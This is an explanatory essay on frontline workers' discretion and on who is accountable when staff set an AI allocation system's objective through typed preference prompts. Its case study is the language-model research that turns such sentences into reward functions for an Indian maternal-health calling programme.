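# Frontline discretion over AI objectives and who is accountable for the results

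## Frontline discretion, AI objectives and accountability: the basic ideas

Most people meet the state through a caseworker, a nurse, a housing clerk or a police officer. These frontline workers decide who gets help, how much and how soon, within rules that others wrote. Their discretion is their freedom to choose among actions that the rules permit or leave open. Researchers in public administration have argued for decades about how much discretion workers should have and who should check how they use it.

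Many agencies now use software in this work, often to rank people, such as families for a support programme, jobseekers for training or patients for a phone call. A ranking system's objective is the result it uses to put one person ahead of another. When designers write the objective as a formula that gives each outcome a number for the system to maximise, the formula is called a reward function. Changing one used to take a programmer. Because language models respond to instructions in ordinary language, a caseworker could type "give priority to families with young children", and the system would rank by a different objective from then on. This kind of instruction is called a preference prompt. Researchers have built a prototype that works in a similar way for a maternal health programme in India.

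No known public service yet lets frontline staff reset an allocation system's objective in plain language, so evidence on who is accountable for the results has to come from related areas: older computer systems, tools whose output staff can set aside, and a long line of research on what frontline workers do with rules.

### Why frontline workers have discretion

The classic account is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a book about American teachers, police officers, welfare workers and judges. Lipsky named these workers street-level bureaucrats, the term researchers still use, and argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Each worker has wide discretion over the benefits and penalties that a client receives, and these individual choices add up. If most clerks in a housing office find elderly applicants more deserving, the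 office has a policy of favouring the elderly, whatever its regulations contain.

Managers often try to write tighter rules, but Lipsky gave three reasons why discretion survives them. First, some situations are too complicated for a fixed format. No police officer can carry instructions for every hostile encounter. Second, some situations call for judgement about a particular person, and the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. Third, discretion supports the status of the job, because it adds to workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker. Adding rules also doesn't reliably reduce discretion. Welfare regulations in Lipsky's time were so extensive and changed so often that staff could apply them only selectively, and they used discretion in choosing which ones to apply.

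Working conditions shape how staff use their discretion. Lipsky listed too few resources for the caseload, demand that grows to meet supply, vague or conflicting goals, performance that is hard to measure, and clients who mostly cannot go elsewhere. Workers cope by taking shortcuts. In one court that Lipsky cites, an observer found that 72 percent of cases took a minute or less.

Staff can undermine a rule they dislike, as they did at the Boston Housing Authority. In December 1968, under pressure from the federal housing department, the authority adopted a scheme to integrate its projects racially. Staff could offer an applicant a home only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios, and an applicant who refused all three went to the bottom of the waiting list. Many employees objected to sending people where they did not want to live, and worried above all about their traditional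 clients, the elderly white poor in the better projects. So they interpreted the exceptions loosely, told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and found some applicants' files but left others lost. Project managers also failed to report vacancies, and the scheme did not work.

Doctors in the Veterans Administration hospitals bent a rule for more sympathetic reasons. The rule barred the hospitals from treating outpatients, except for tests and care before an expected admission. Few patients on the pre-admission lists were admitted, and Lipsky inferred that doctors were using the exception to treat people who needed care but not a hospital stay. When the agency began to permit outpatient treatment, the pre-admission list at one hospital fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months.

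Staff in Boston and in the hospitals replaced the agency's aim with their own, but they had to do it file by file. A preference prompt would let one worker do as much in a sentence. That sentence could also be kept on record, whereas files in Boston were lost.

### From caseworkers to system designers

For a while, computing seemed likely to end frontline discretion. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced the change in two Dutch services, student grants and speeding fines. Officials who awarded grants once had a great deal of discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. By the early 1980s, officials pressed a button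 to accept what the computer proposed, which Bovens and Zouridis call a "screen-level" bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer produced the decision. A person looked at the case only if the student objected. Speeding fines were also automated in 1990, with a camera, a central computer and a fixed penalty.

Bovens and Zouridis call the final stage of this shift a system-level bureaucracy, in which nobody routinely handles individual cases. The remaining discretion belongs to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn a statute into decision trees. They have to settle what vague terms mean, and each choice governs every case that follows. For instance, the designers of the Dutch grant system built their interpretation of the travel expense rules into the software, and an administrative court later rejected that interpretation.

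Bovens and Zouridis treated this more as a problem of political control than of legality, because designers write the rules rather than apply them as caseworkers do. They wanted parliament to be able to check and adjust how law is translated into software, and agencies to publish their decision trees online. They also wanted hardship clauses that would let citizens raise circumstances the algorithm ignores.

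They limited their claim to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and left open whether it would extend to teaching, nursing or policing. They also expected automation to be easier where the law has an if/then form than where it only lists interests for an official to weigh. Ranking families for scarce help is closer to weighing interests. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later extended the argument to organisations that use data science to optimise their resources and interventions, which brings it closer to the systems discussed here.

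Others think it is too simple to say that frontline staff are losing discretion. *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2024) called the worry "understandable but imprecise". *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2026) argued that AI redistributes discretion across levels of an organisation, professional roles and dealings with citizens. In Valencia, civil servants use an early-warning system for irregularities in public purchasing. They treat its alerts as starting points, set them aside when they see fit, and tell IT staff how to refine the risk indicators. In two Swedish municipalities, caseworkers and IT staff together adjust the rules of an automated routine when it misclassifies applications for social assistance.

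These examples are illustrations in a conceptual paper, and Goldsmith and Yang report drawbacks as well as benefits. The Spanish inspectors were unsure who was responsible, and Danish caseworkers noticed that predictive scores drew attention towards "easier" clients. Still, frontline staff in Valencia and Sweden come close to reshaping what a system does. In both places the change passes through a technical team, so at least one other person can object, but a preference prompt could remove that person from the process.

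### Overrides, inputs and objectives

A frontline worker can influence a ranking system by overriding one of its outputs, changing its inputs, or changing its objective. An invented example shows how much these differ.

A town has two places on a family-support programme, and six families want one. The system holds two marks out of ten for each family, one for the risk of losing its home and one for its children's needs. The agency's objective counts housing three times as heavily:

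score = 3 × housing risk + children's needs

| Family | Housing risk | Children's needs | Original score (rank) | Score after the prompt (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 29 (1st) | 15 (6th) |
| B | 8 | 4 | 28 (2nd) | 20 (5th) |
| C | 7 | 5 | 26 (3rd) | 22 (4th) |
| D | 5 | 9 | 24 (4th) | 32 (1st) |
| E | 4 | 7 | 19 (5th) | 25 (3rd) |
| F | 2 | 8 | 14 (6th) | 26 (2nd) |

Under the original objective, A and B get the places. A caseworker who knows only family D is convinced that D should have one.

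The caseworker can override the system by departing from its output in this one case. D gets a place and B, the lower-ranked of the two winners, loses one, but no score changes. The file shows both the recommendation and the decision that departed from it, so B can contest a specific decision and name the person who made it.

The caseworker can instead go back to the form and raise D's housing risk from 5 to 7, which lifts D's score from 24 to 30 and puts D first. The outcome is the same as with the override (A and D in, B out), but the file shows a worker who followed the system. This is an honest correction if D's housing really is that precarious. Otherwise it is gaming, which means meeting a measured target or score in a way that defeats its purpose.

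Now suppose that the caseworker can type "children's needs should count for more", and that the system responds by swapping the weights:

score = housing risk + 3 × children's needs

All six families change rank. D comes first, as the caseworker wanted. F, previously last, gets the other place, and A drops from first to last. The caseworker has never met A or F. The new objective will also apply to next month's applicants, unless somebody changes it back before then.

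The sentence also did not fix the weights. If the system had used a milder weighting, with three parts housing to two parts children, D would have scored 33 and B 32, and F would have stayed last with 22. Whether B or F gets the second place depends on a number that the caseworker did not enter and may never see.

Changing the objective still has the advantage that F, for whom no caseworker spoke up, is judged by the same standard as D, whereas an override helps only the family the worker happens to know. But while a caseworker who overrides is doing what Lipsky described, one who changes the objective is writing the rule for everyone, as Bovens and Zouridis described, and may be doing so under Lipsky's conditions, short of time and with one client in mind.

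### Accountability and its forums

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The word is often used more loosely, to mean little more than good conduct. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a supervisor, a court or a parliament. The consequences can be informal, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot punish anyone, but a critical finding can move a parliament to put pressure on a minister. Bovens does require that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

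Transparency is therefore not enough for accountability. Suppose the town keeps a perfect audit trail, a record of who changed the objective, when and why. If no particular body has the job of reading it and questioning the caseworker, nobody has held the caseworker to account. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control, which steers conduct beforehand through orders, directives and limits. A ban on certain objectives is a form of control, as is a screen that previews who would lose a place. Such controls may prevent a bad change, but they do not oblige anyone to justify one afterwards. Accountability can also affect conduct beforehand, because people who expect to face questions tend to adjust what they do.

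Scholars sort the forums in overlapping ways. Romzek and Dubnick (1987), in *Accountability in the Public Sector*, distinguished legal, political, bureaucratic and professional accountability. Hupe and Hill (2007), in *Street-level bureaucracy and public accountability*, reconsidered accountability for frontline workers. In Goldsmith and Yang's summary of that scheme, political accountability is to supervisors, professional accountability is to peers and their standards, and participatory accountability is to clients and citizens. Bovens adds auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen as a separate group.

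A worker who answers to all of these forums faces what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, since each forum wants different information and judges by different criteria. Adding forums can even make things worse. Romzek and Dubnick argued that, before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, NASA's pursuit of political and bureaucratic accountability had distracted it from its strength, its professional standards.

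Most of these forums examine single cases, which creates a practical difficulty for the six families. Family A, which was refused a place, can complain about its own score, but the system computed that score correctly. Family A's caseworker may not know that a colleague changed the objective. A professional body could examine how the colleague treated Family D and find nothing wrong. A court might get further, as the Dutch court did when it rejected the designers' reading of the travel rules, but it needs a claimant who has discovered that there is a rule to challenge. Supervisors are better placed if they see changes to the objective as well as decisions on cases.

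When Harvard Kennedy School asked whether audits, regulations and public input are equipped for AI, Goldsmith answered "Not fully" and called for continuous auditing and clear escalation procedures. Under an escalation rule, certain decisions or concerns must go to a higher or outside authority. If the town had required this for any change that reorders other workers' cases, a second person would have seen the prompt before it affected family A.

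### The problem of many hands

Even a forum that notices the change must work out whom to question. Thompson (1980) described this general difficulty as the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. For Thompson, personal responsibility depends on whether someone's conduct helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted willingly, and officials who make excuses dispute one or the other.

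In the town, family A still has no place, and each of those involved has a truthful excuse. The caseworker asked for children to count for more but did not choose the weights. The company built the tool that turned this request into weights, but it did not make the request. A manager approved the use of prompts in general and never saw this one. The colleague who gave F the place followed the list.

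Bovens sets out four ways for a forum to deal with this problem. It can hold the organisation liable as a body, which avoids having to identify the individuals responsible. It can hold the person at the top responsible for everything. It can blame any one member for the whole, which is rarely fair outside small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution, as a medical tribunal does with a doctor. Bovens finds this last approach the most defensible morally, but it requires the most detailed evidence. Here, the forum would need the prompt, the resulting weights and the names of those who could have stopped the change.

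Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argued that individuals are responsible for more failures than the usual excuses suggest. Responsibility is easier to assign when the failure is described narrowly. "Family A lost its place" has many causes, but only one or two people may be responsible for the fact that "nobody checked who would lose a place before the new objective took effect". Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because competent officials should expect common patterns of fault even if they could not foresee the particular mistake. Thompson criticised the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to name individuals. Its report found that "information was not shared", which did not tell readers whose job to redesign to prevent a repeat.

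When blame for a past failure cannot be assigned, Thompson would appoint named overseers with a duty to monitor an organisation's design and to change it, or recommend changes, when it is defective. If they neglect that duty, everyone knows whom to question, even if many people caused the failure. Thompson admits the irony of adding people to solve a problem caused by having too many people involved. The overseers also need enough information and independence to act, and they could easily miss a sentence typed by a frontline worker. When such a sentence changes what a system does for people the worker has never met, which forum can question the change, and whom can it hold to account?

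## Maternal health calls in India: turning a sentence into an objective

Researchers have come closest to such a sentence in a phone programme for pregnant women and new mothers in India. ARMMAN, a non-profit in Mumbai, runs mMitra, which sends each woman a recorded voice message every week through pregnancy and the baby's first year. The messages last a minute or two and cover topics such as nutrition and breastfeeding. About 90 percent of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of a five-year research project with ARMMAN.

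Many women stop listening, and roughly 22 percent drop out within three months. ARMMAN's health workers therefore phone some of them personally to encourage them, answer questions and sort out practical problems. The workers cannot call everyone, so from April 2022 a system called SAHELI drew up the weekly call list. It had served more than 350,000 mothers by the time the project ended in summer 2025. ARMMAN is a charity rather than a public agency, but like the agencies Lipsky described, it has more people in need than its staff can serve.

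### How SAHELI ranks mothers

SAHELI treats the call list as a "restless multi-armed bandit", a problem named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler with few coins has to decide which of many machines to play. Here each mother is an arm, and a phone call is a coin. The problem is called restless because a mother's listening habits can change even if nobody calls her.

Each week, a mother's state is 1 ("engaged") if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise. A model uses details such as her age, education, income and language to estimate how likely she is to be engaged next week from each state, with and without a call from a health worker. The health workers have time for at most K calls a week.

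The objective is the reward function R(s) = s, where s is the mother's state. An engaged week earns one point and any other week earns nothing, whoever the mother is. The system tries to maximize total points over the long run, counting later weeks somewhat less.

Working out the best schedule for thousands of women would take too much computation, so SAHELI uses a shortcut called the Whittle index. A mother's index is the smallest hypothetical bonus for not calling her that would make not calling as attractive to the system as calling. The more a call would help her, the larger the bonus would have to be. The system ranks the mothers by this number, and the top K get a call.

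An invented example with three mothers and one call shows what makes the index high. It covers only the week ahead to keep the arithmetic easy, so the index equals the gain from a call.

| Mother | Chance of listening if called | Chance if not called | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| R | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Q gets the call. R is the least likely to listen, but a call would barely change that. The fixed objective gives equal weight to every mother's listening, which still leaves some of the hardest-to-reach women off the call list.

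### What the trials found

Researchers tested an early version of the model on 23,003 women over seven weeks. They compared its call list with a rota, in which workers phoned women in turn, and with no calls. The model's calls reduced the usual decline in listening by 32 percent compared with no calls (p = 0.044). The rota reduced it by only 5 percent, which could easily be chance. Compared with the rota, the model's calls reduced the decline by 28 percent, but this result was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.098).

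A six-week trial with 9,000 women compared two ways of training the model. The original method trained it to predict listening accurately, then used the predictions to build the call list. The newer method, decision-focused learning, trained the model directly on how well the resulting list would work. Compared with no calls, decision-focused learning reduced the decline in listening by 31 percent, and the original method reduced it by 10 percent.

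Neither trial established whether extra listening improved anyone's health. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) took up that question in *Beyond Listenership*, randomly assigning 34,453 women to either a group eligible for calls or a control group. Interviewers who did not know each woman's group later completed 1,554 interviews. The average score for taking calcium pills after delivery was 0.31 among women who had received a call and 0.24 among similar women in the control group (p = 0.041). Women who had received a call also scored higher on a question about the baby's birth weight (p = 0.008) and on taking iron pills, though the iron result was weaker (p = 0.098).

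This is encouraging but not conclusive. With 23 survey questions, about one would be expected to pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. The called group included only women who had answered the health worker's call, and they may differ from women who didn't answer. Dasgupta and colleagues matched the groups on the Whittle index to reduce such differences. The survey also compared calling with not calling, so it is better evidence for the value of calling than for the value of choosing whom to call.

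The objective remained a proxy. It counts a woman who hears 31 seconds of a message the same as one who hears all of it, and it gives no direct reward when a mother takes her calcium.

### From a sentence to a reward function

Because R(s) = s treats all mothers alike, a programme that wants to favour a particular group has to rewrite it. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, gave this job to a language model, Google's Gemini Pro. Their method works as follows:

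1. A person types a preference, such as "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution."
2. The language model receives the sentence and a list of the recorded features of each mother, and writes two candidate reward functions as short lines of code.
3. The program trains a calling policy on each candidate and simulates the results.
4. For each candidate, it produces a table of outcomes, with the share of all engaged weeks that came from each age group, income bracket, language group and so on.
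5. The language model reads the tables and picks the candidate that best fits the sentence.
6. The winning candidate goes into the instructions for another round of proposals.

The typed sentence is the only human input that the method requires. Behari and colleagues call the last three steps "reflection".

They tested the method in a simulation built from data on 7,668 mothers. They wrote 16 prompts and ran each with 200 random seeds, drawing a sample of 48 mothers for each seed. For every prompt, they also wrote by hand the reward function that they had in mind, and used it to score the results:

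normalised score = (result − random result) / (handwritten result − random result)

Calling women at random scores 0, and a policy trained on the handwritten function scores 1. The default objective, R(s) = s, averaged 0.57. The language model's reward functions averaged 0.87 without reflection and 0.93 with it. But on a prompt that favoured both the youngest and the oldest mothers, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.92 with reflection.

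These scores measure how well the system followed the researchers' reading of each sentence, not whether a health worker would have read it the same way or what happened to women whom the sentence left out.

The word "slightly" illustrates the problem. For the prompt about the oldest mothers, the handwritten function was 0.1s + 2s × (oldest group). An engaged week earns 2.1 points for a woman in that group and 0.1 for anyone else, a ratio of 21 to 1. One function that the language model wrote was s + 0.2s × (oldest group), a ratio of 1.2 to 1. If R is the only one of the three invented mothers in the oldest group, the two functions produce different call lists:

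| Mother | Index under the default | Index under the handwritten function | Index under the language model's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.35 | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| R | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.06 |

Under the handwritten function, R gets the call, even though the call would raise Q's chance of listening by seven times as much. Under the language model's function, Q keeps it. Most people would probably say that 1.2 to 1 is closer to "slightly". But 21 to 1 counted as the right answer in the test, and the method's average score on this prompt was still 0.99, so a method can evidently get a high average score with very different weights.

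The term "oldest" is no clearer. The handwritten function favoured only women aged 51 to 60, an odd target for a maternity programme. In one published run, the language model proposed favouring women over 30 or over 40, and a health worker might well have meant something like that.

### The "Technically Challenged" prompt

Behari and colleagues included one deliberately vague prompt, which asked the system to infer which women might have technical difficulties reaching a phone and to give them slight preference. The researchers had in mind women who use a phone belonging to their husband or family.

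In a published run, the language model proposed two reward functions. One favoured women aged 31 to 50 who used a husband's or family phone, which was close to the intended meaning apart from the age limit. The other awarded points for being young, for speaking Gujarati and for using a family phone:

(5 × aged 10–20 + 4 × aged 21–30 + 3 × Gujarati speaker + 2 × family phone + 1) × s

The language model chose this second function. The table below shows how many points an engaged week would earn for different women. Only the ratios within a column matter.

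| Woman | Intended function | Chosen function |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 35, speaks Marathi, uses husband's phone | 2.1 | 1 |
| Aged 35, speaks Marathi, uses family phone | 2.1 | 3 |
| Aged 35, speaks Marathi, owns phone | 0.1 | 1 |
| Aged 25, speaks Marathi, owns phone | 0.1 | 5 |
| Aged 25, speaks Gujarati, owns phone | 0.1 | 8 |

A 35-year-old who depends on her husband's phone gets no advantage, while a 25-year-old with her own phone counts five times as much.

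The outcome tables did not show this. Women using a husband's or family phone accounted for 66.2 percent of engaged weeks under the chosen function and 65.3 percent under the alternative, so the language model's choice looked reasonable from the tables alone. Gujarati speakers made up 0 percent of engaged weeks in both tables, so the bonus for them had no visible effect. In a district with many Gujarati speakers, the same line of code could change who gets called.

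The method still averaged 0.92 on this prompt. Behari and colleagues suggest that the language model may have found other features that correlate with phone access. Those features may be good enough for the average result, but they are a poor basis for explaining to a particular woman why she did not get a call. The researchers conclude that vague prompts may need more human input.

### Previewing the effects

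The earlier method was too slow for a health worker to use at a desk, so Verma, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *PRIORITY2REWARD*, built a faster version with a dashboard. A health worker types a preference, the language model proposes four reward functions, and the program simulates each one ten times. The demonstration used data on 2,100 women, with 210 calls a week over 12 weeks.

The dashboard then shows the worker one set of charts on how calls are distributed across groups and another on engagement. Each chart compares the new reward function with the default, and the worker can click through for more detail. Verma, Nguyen and colleagues want the tool to bring community volunteers and health workers into planning decisions.

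A preview like this is a useful safeguard. A worker who typed "prioritise low-income mothers" could see which age or language groups would receive fewer calls. The chart of calls is especially helpful because engagement figures include many women who would have listened anyway, so those figures can hide a large change in who gets help.

But a preview only works if someone looks at it, understands it and is willing to act on it. It can also miss effects, because the charts cover only groups the designers chose in advance and women in the current data. They would not show the effect of a bonus for Gujarati speakers until some enrolled. The person checking the charts is also the one who wanted the change. The published design requires no one else's approval and sets no limit on which groups a worker may favour. Later designs try to handle the further problem of conflicts between several priorities.

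Later work has tried to make the language model cheaper to run. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model to write reward functions in one step, without repeated simulation. An open model would also let a charity keep sensitive data away from an outside company's model. The small model scored slightly below the Decision-Language Model on the handwritten functions.

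The training needed thousands of pairs of reward functions with the better one labelled. Human judgements would have been expensive, so Kim and colleagues used a second language model to choose the better function in each pair, for 190 prompts. No health workers contributed to those labels. When prompted to prefer young and elderly women, a model trained in the standard way also gave bonuses for low education and low income. The improved method dropped the income bonus but kept the education bonus.

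All of this language steering took place in simulation. Behari and colleagues wrote their prompts in English and called for tests in Indian languages. This gap is important because health workers speak to mothers in Hindi or Marathi. In their review, Verma and colleagues mention language steering only as research that followed from SAHELI, and there is no known field use by health workers.

The most similar later project is in Ethiopia, where the Ministry of Health is upgrading rural health posts. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026) describes a method in which a language model applies experts' preferences directly to the choice of sites, without first writing a reward function. *Generative AI for Social Impact* (2026) presents this as a way to include knowledge that objectives and training data rarely capture. However, these experts are planning where to build and are not frontline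 workers dealing with individual clients.

### Who set the priorities in practice

*Public Health Calls for/with AI* (Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues, 2023), an ethnography of the deployed system, shows that health workers were far from setting its objective. The researchers observed the programme in Mumbai for about 90 hours in 2022 and conducted 24 interviews. They disguise the organisations' names, but one of the researchers works for ARMMAN and the details match mMitra.

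The charity's programme staff and the outside developers made the main decisions together. The charity defined engagement as 30 seconds of listening. Each week, the developers' model produced a list, a member of the charity's staff distributed it, and the names appeared in an app on the callers' phones. Callers had to try calling each woman up to three times. The app showed a woman's name, age, stage of pregnancy and previous call attempts, but not her listening behaviour.

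The charity kept the AI in the background so that it would not influence conversations or reduce the callers' autonomy. Callers had no say in the ranking that put a woman on the list, but they had considerable discretion over how to help her once someone picked up. They moved messages to a time when the husband would be home with the phone, corrected delivery dates, and stopped the messages after a miscarriage.

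Their experience did reach the designers indirectly. Callers became discouraged when nobody answered, and one complained that none of her calls were connecting. As a compromise, the designers excluded women who had never answered a message, assuming that their numbers no longer worked. Some of those women may have had poor reception or no phone of their own, and staff agreed that it was important to reach women with such difficulties. Dasgupta and colleagues describe similar rules in their later trial, where a woman had to have answered a message in the previous four weeks and could receive only one call. Such rules apply before the reward function does, so a preference prompt would not make an excluded woman eligible.

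The callers' knowledge is the best argument for letting them type a preference. A call centre team leader estimated that husbands answered about 40 percent of the calls. Callers also knew that many women moved to their parents' home late in pregnancy and lost access to the phone. A caller who could put this into a sentence might correct an oversight by the designers.

Yet an objective written as a sentence can only use the data in the system. Ismail and colleagues found that most of the hospital supervisors who registered the women did not ask about income, but estimated it from the husband's occupation or sometimes from their impression of the family. The charity later changed the form to record the occupation instead. If a caller had typed "prioritise low-income mothers" before that change, the system would have ranked women partly by the supervisors' guesses, and the dashboard would have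 shown the result as a precise percentage.

People also disagreed about what the system was for. One programme manager cared about how many women it kept from dropping out. The charity also monitored how many calls women answered, and callers cared about what happened during the conversation. Staff broadly wanted the model to be fair to marginalised women but never defined what that meant. In early results, newer models beat a simple rota by a smaller margin than in the first trial. Ismail and colleagues suggest that these models may have been choosing women who were more marginalised and harder to engage. If so, the weaker result on the official objective might have reflected a priority that staff supported but nobody had written down as the goal.

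### What a health worker could explain

A mother might ask why her neighbour got a call and she did not. The question is fair, though the stakes are lower than in the housing example because she still receives the weekly messages and can request a call herself. Under SAHELI, a caller could tell her little more than that the neighbour's name was on the list. Programme staff could explain the eligibility rules and the 30-second target, but only a developer could explain the index.

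With a preference prompt, the health worker could say more. She could repeat the sentence she typed, give her reasons for it, and describe what the dashboard showed. She might say she wanted to help women who relied on someone else's phone. If the system had used the function from the "Technically Challenged" run, that answer would be honest but wrong, because the list would have favoured younger women.

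Someone who could read the code would see the mismatch, but not why the language model chose that function, because Behari and colleagues instructed the model to reply with only the number of its choice. A forum would therefore need the rejected candidates, the outcome tables and the data behind them, as well as the prompt and the final weights.

Behari and colleagues expect health experts to monitor the outcome tables and step in when a policy goes wrong. At ARMMAN, the people who could do that were programme staff and developers. With the dashboard, much of that job would fall to the health worker who typed the sentence. She would then have to answer for weights she did not choose and a ranking she could not fully explain.

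## Conflicting priorities and side effects: two designs that constrain staff instructions

A health worker who can steer the call list with a sentence may well want two things at once. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries", where the beneficiaries are women in the ARMMAN phone programme. The total number of calls stays the same, so if the low-income women and the older women are mostly different people, each extra call to one group is unavailable to the other.

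The word "and" is also ambiguous. A reward function could give points only for women who belong to both groups, or it could give points for each characteristic separately:

| Woman | Points per engaged week if she must be both | Points per engaged week if each counts |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, older | 1 | 2 |
| Low income, younger | 0 | 1 |
| Higher income, older | 0 | 1 |
| Higher income, younger | 0 | 0 |

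The instructions that Verma and colleagues gave the language model for the ARMMAN data included a sample answer that used the narrow reading of "older and rich". This example may have biased the result toward that reading before any health worker entered a request.

Both functions assign zero reward to younger women with higher incomes, so these women would get calls only if any were left over, even though the prompt never mentioned them. Side effects are harder to foresee when characteristics are correlated. In one simulation, the prompt "Prioritize agents with low income" raised engagement among low-income women but lowered it among highly educated women, which a health worker might neither expect nor want.

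### A selection rule outside the language model

Verma and colleagues found that the Decision-Language Model chose erratically among its own reward functions. Some choices strongly favoured one of the two groups in the prompt. Others were inefficient, because another candidate function would have served both groups at least as well.

Their alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, still uses a language model to write candidate reward functions, but an ordinary program chooses among them. Social choice is the study of how to combine several people's preferences into one decision. Here the clauses of the prompt take the place of voters, and the reward functions are the options.

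The first component, the generator, works much as before. The language model writes four reward functions in each of five rounds, which makes a pool of 20. Some may be poor. In one published example, the request was to focus on young mothers, but the function had no term for age and instead rewarded women who had completed the sixth to ninth grades.

A scorer then rates every candidate function in the pool on each clause. In the version that performed best, the program runs the older method on a single clause, such as "prioritise older beneficiaries", to get a reward function for that clause alone. It then simulates each candidate and uses that reward function to measure the improvement over the default. In a version that needs less computation, the language model gives each candidate a score from 1 to 5. In both versions, a language model still determines what "older" means, but it no longer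 determines how to balance older women against low-income women.

That job belongs to the adjudicator, which combines the scores using a rule that the user selects. Verma and colleagues tested three:

- **Utilitarian:** choose the candidate with the highest sum of scores.
- **Nash:** choose the candidate with the highest product.
- **Egalitarian:** choose the candidate whose lowest score is highest.

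Suppose the pool contains only two candidates, X and Y:

| Candidate | Gain for low-income women | Gain for older women | Sum | Product | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | 11 | 30 | 5 |

The utilitarian rule picks X, while the Nash and egalitarian rules pick Y. Those two rules can also disagree with each other. If the pool also held a candidate Z with gains of 8 and 4 (sum 12, product 32, lowest gain 4), the Nash rule would pick Z, while the utilitarian rule would still pick X and the egalitarian rule Y.

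All three rules belong to one family, the generalised p-mean. For n positive scores, it is

f(s) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the utilitarian rule. The formula approaches the Nash rule as p approaches 0, and the egalitarian rule as p falls towards minus infinity. The scores must be positive, since two losses multiplied together would look like a gain.

X ranks above Y when p = 0.7 and below it when p = 0.6, and few health workers could say which value they wanted. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, point out that small changes in p can produce very different policies, and they propose offering a short menu instead. For any p, some policy on the menu achieves at least a chosen fraction of the best possible result. In a health example with that fraction set at 60 percent, the menu had three policies, with charts showing how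 each affected women by age and education, so staff could choose by looking at who gains.

### Results in simulation

Verma and colleagues ran simulations the same size as the dashboard demonstration, with 210 calls a week for 2,100 women. The women's characteristics and their listening habits without calls came from ARMMAN's records, but these contained too few calls to estimate reliably how much a call helps, so the researchers generated those effects artificially. The simulations therefore test the selection method better than they predict results for real mothers.

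With 12 prompts that each favoured two groups, the average changes in engagement, compared with the default objective, were as follows:

| Method | Sum of the two groups' changes | Change for the worse-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | +6.2% | −5.3% |
| Social Choice Language Model, utilitarian | +21.5% | +2.2% |
| Social Choice Language Model, egalitarian | +11.5% | +2.1% |

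Under the older model, one of the two groups that the prompt was meant to help typically ended up worse off than with no prompt. The new model avoided this on average. The egalitarian rule is designed to protect the worse-served group, but it did no better for that group than the utilitarian rule. This may be partly because the scorer and the final evaluation used different measures.

In these figures, "low" and "high" each refer to only the most extreme bracket. When Verma and colleagues widened the definition to three brackets, the utilitarian result fell from a gain of 21.5 percent to a loss of 3.4 percent. The older model's loss was larger, at 8.7 percent. A health worker who had the wider groups in mind would therefore have left them slightly worse off on balance, even with the new method.

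The researchers also tried to prevent side effects by adding a request to leave engagement unchanged across any characteristic the prompt did not mention. They measured the unintended shift with the earth mover's distance, which calculates how much of one distribution must move, and how far, to match another. A distance of zero means no change. The averages below also include six prompts that favoured a single group.

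| Method | Gain for favoured groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model, priorities only | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Decision-Language Model, with the request added in words | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Social Choice Language Model, priorities only | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Social Choice Language Model, with the request added to the selector | 15.4% | 0.099 |

Asking the older model to avoid side effects barely reduced them and eliminated the intended gain. Adding the same aim to the outside selector cut side effects by about two-thirds and kept the gain. This is good evidence for putting a limit in the selector, where it has its own score, rather than in a language model's prompt.

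However, this protection depends on somebody remembering to add the extra request. Without it, the new model's side effects were slightly larger than the older model's. Like the dashboard's charts, the tests covered only characteristics chosen in advance, in this case age, income and education.

The request to avoid side effects adds one more score to the total. It doesn't ban side effects, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh that score. For example, a candidate that scores 1 for the priority and 0 for avoiding side effects totals 1, which beats a more careful candidate that scores 0.5 and 0.4 and totals 0.9.

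Total engagement also fell, because the favoured women were not always those a call would help most. When the priorities were the only aims, total engagement was 5.4 percent lower under the new model than under the default. Adding "maximise total engagement" as another aim reduced the loss to 3.9 percent.

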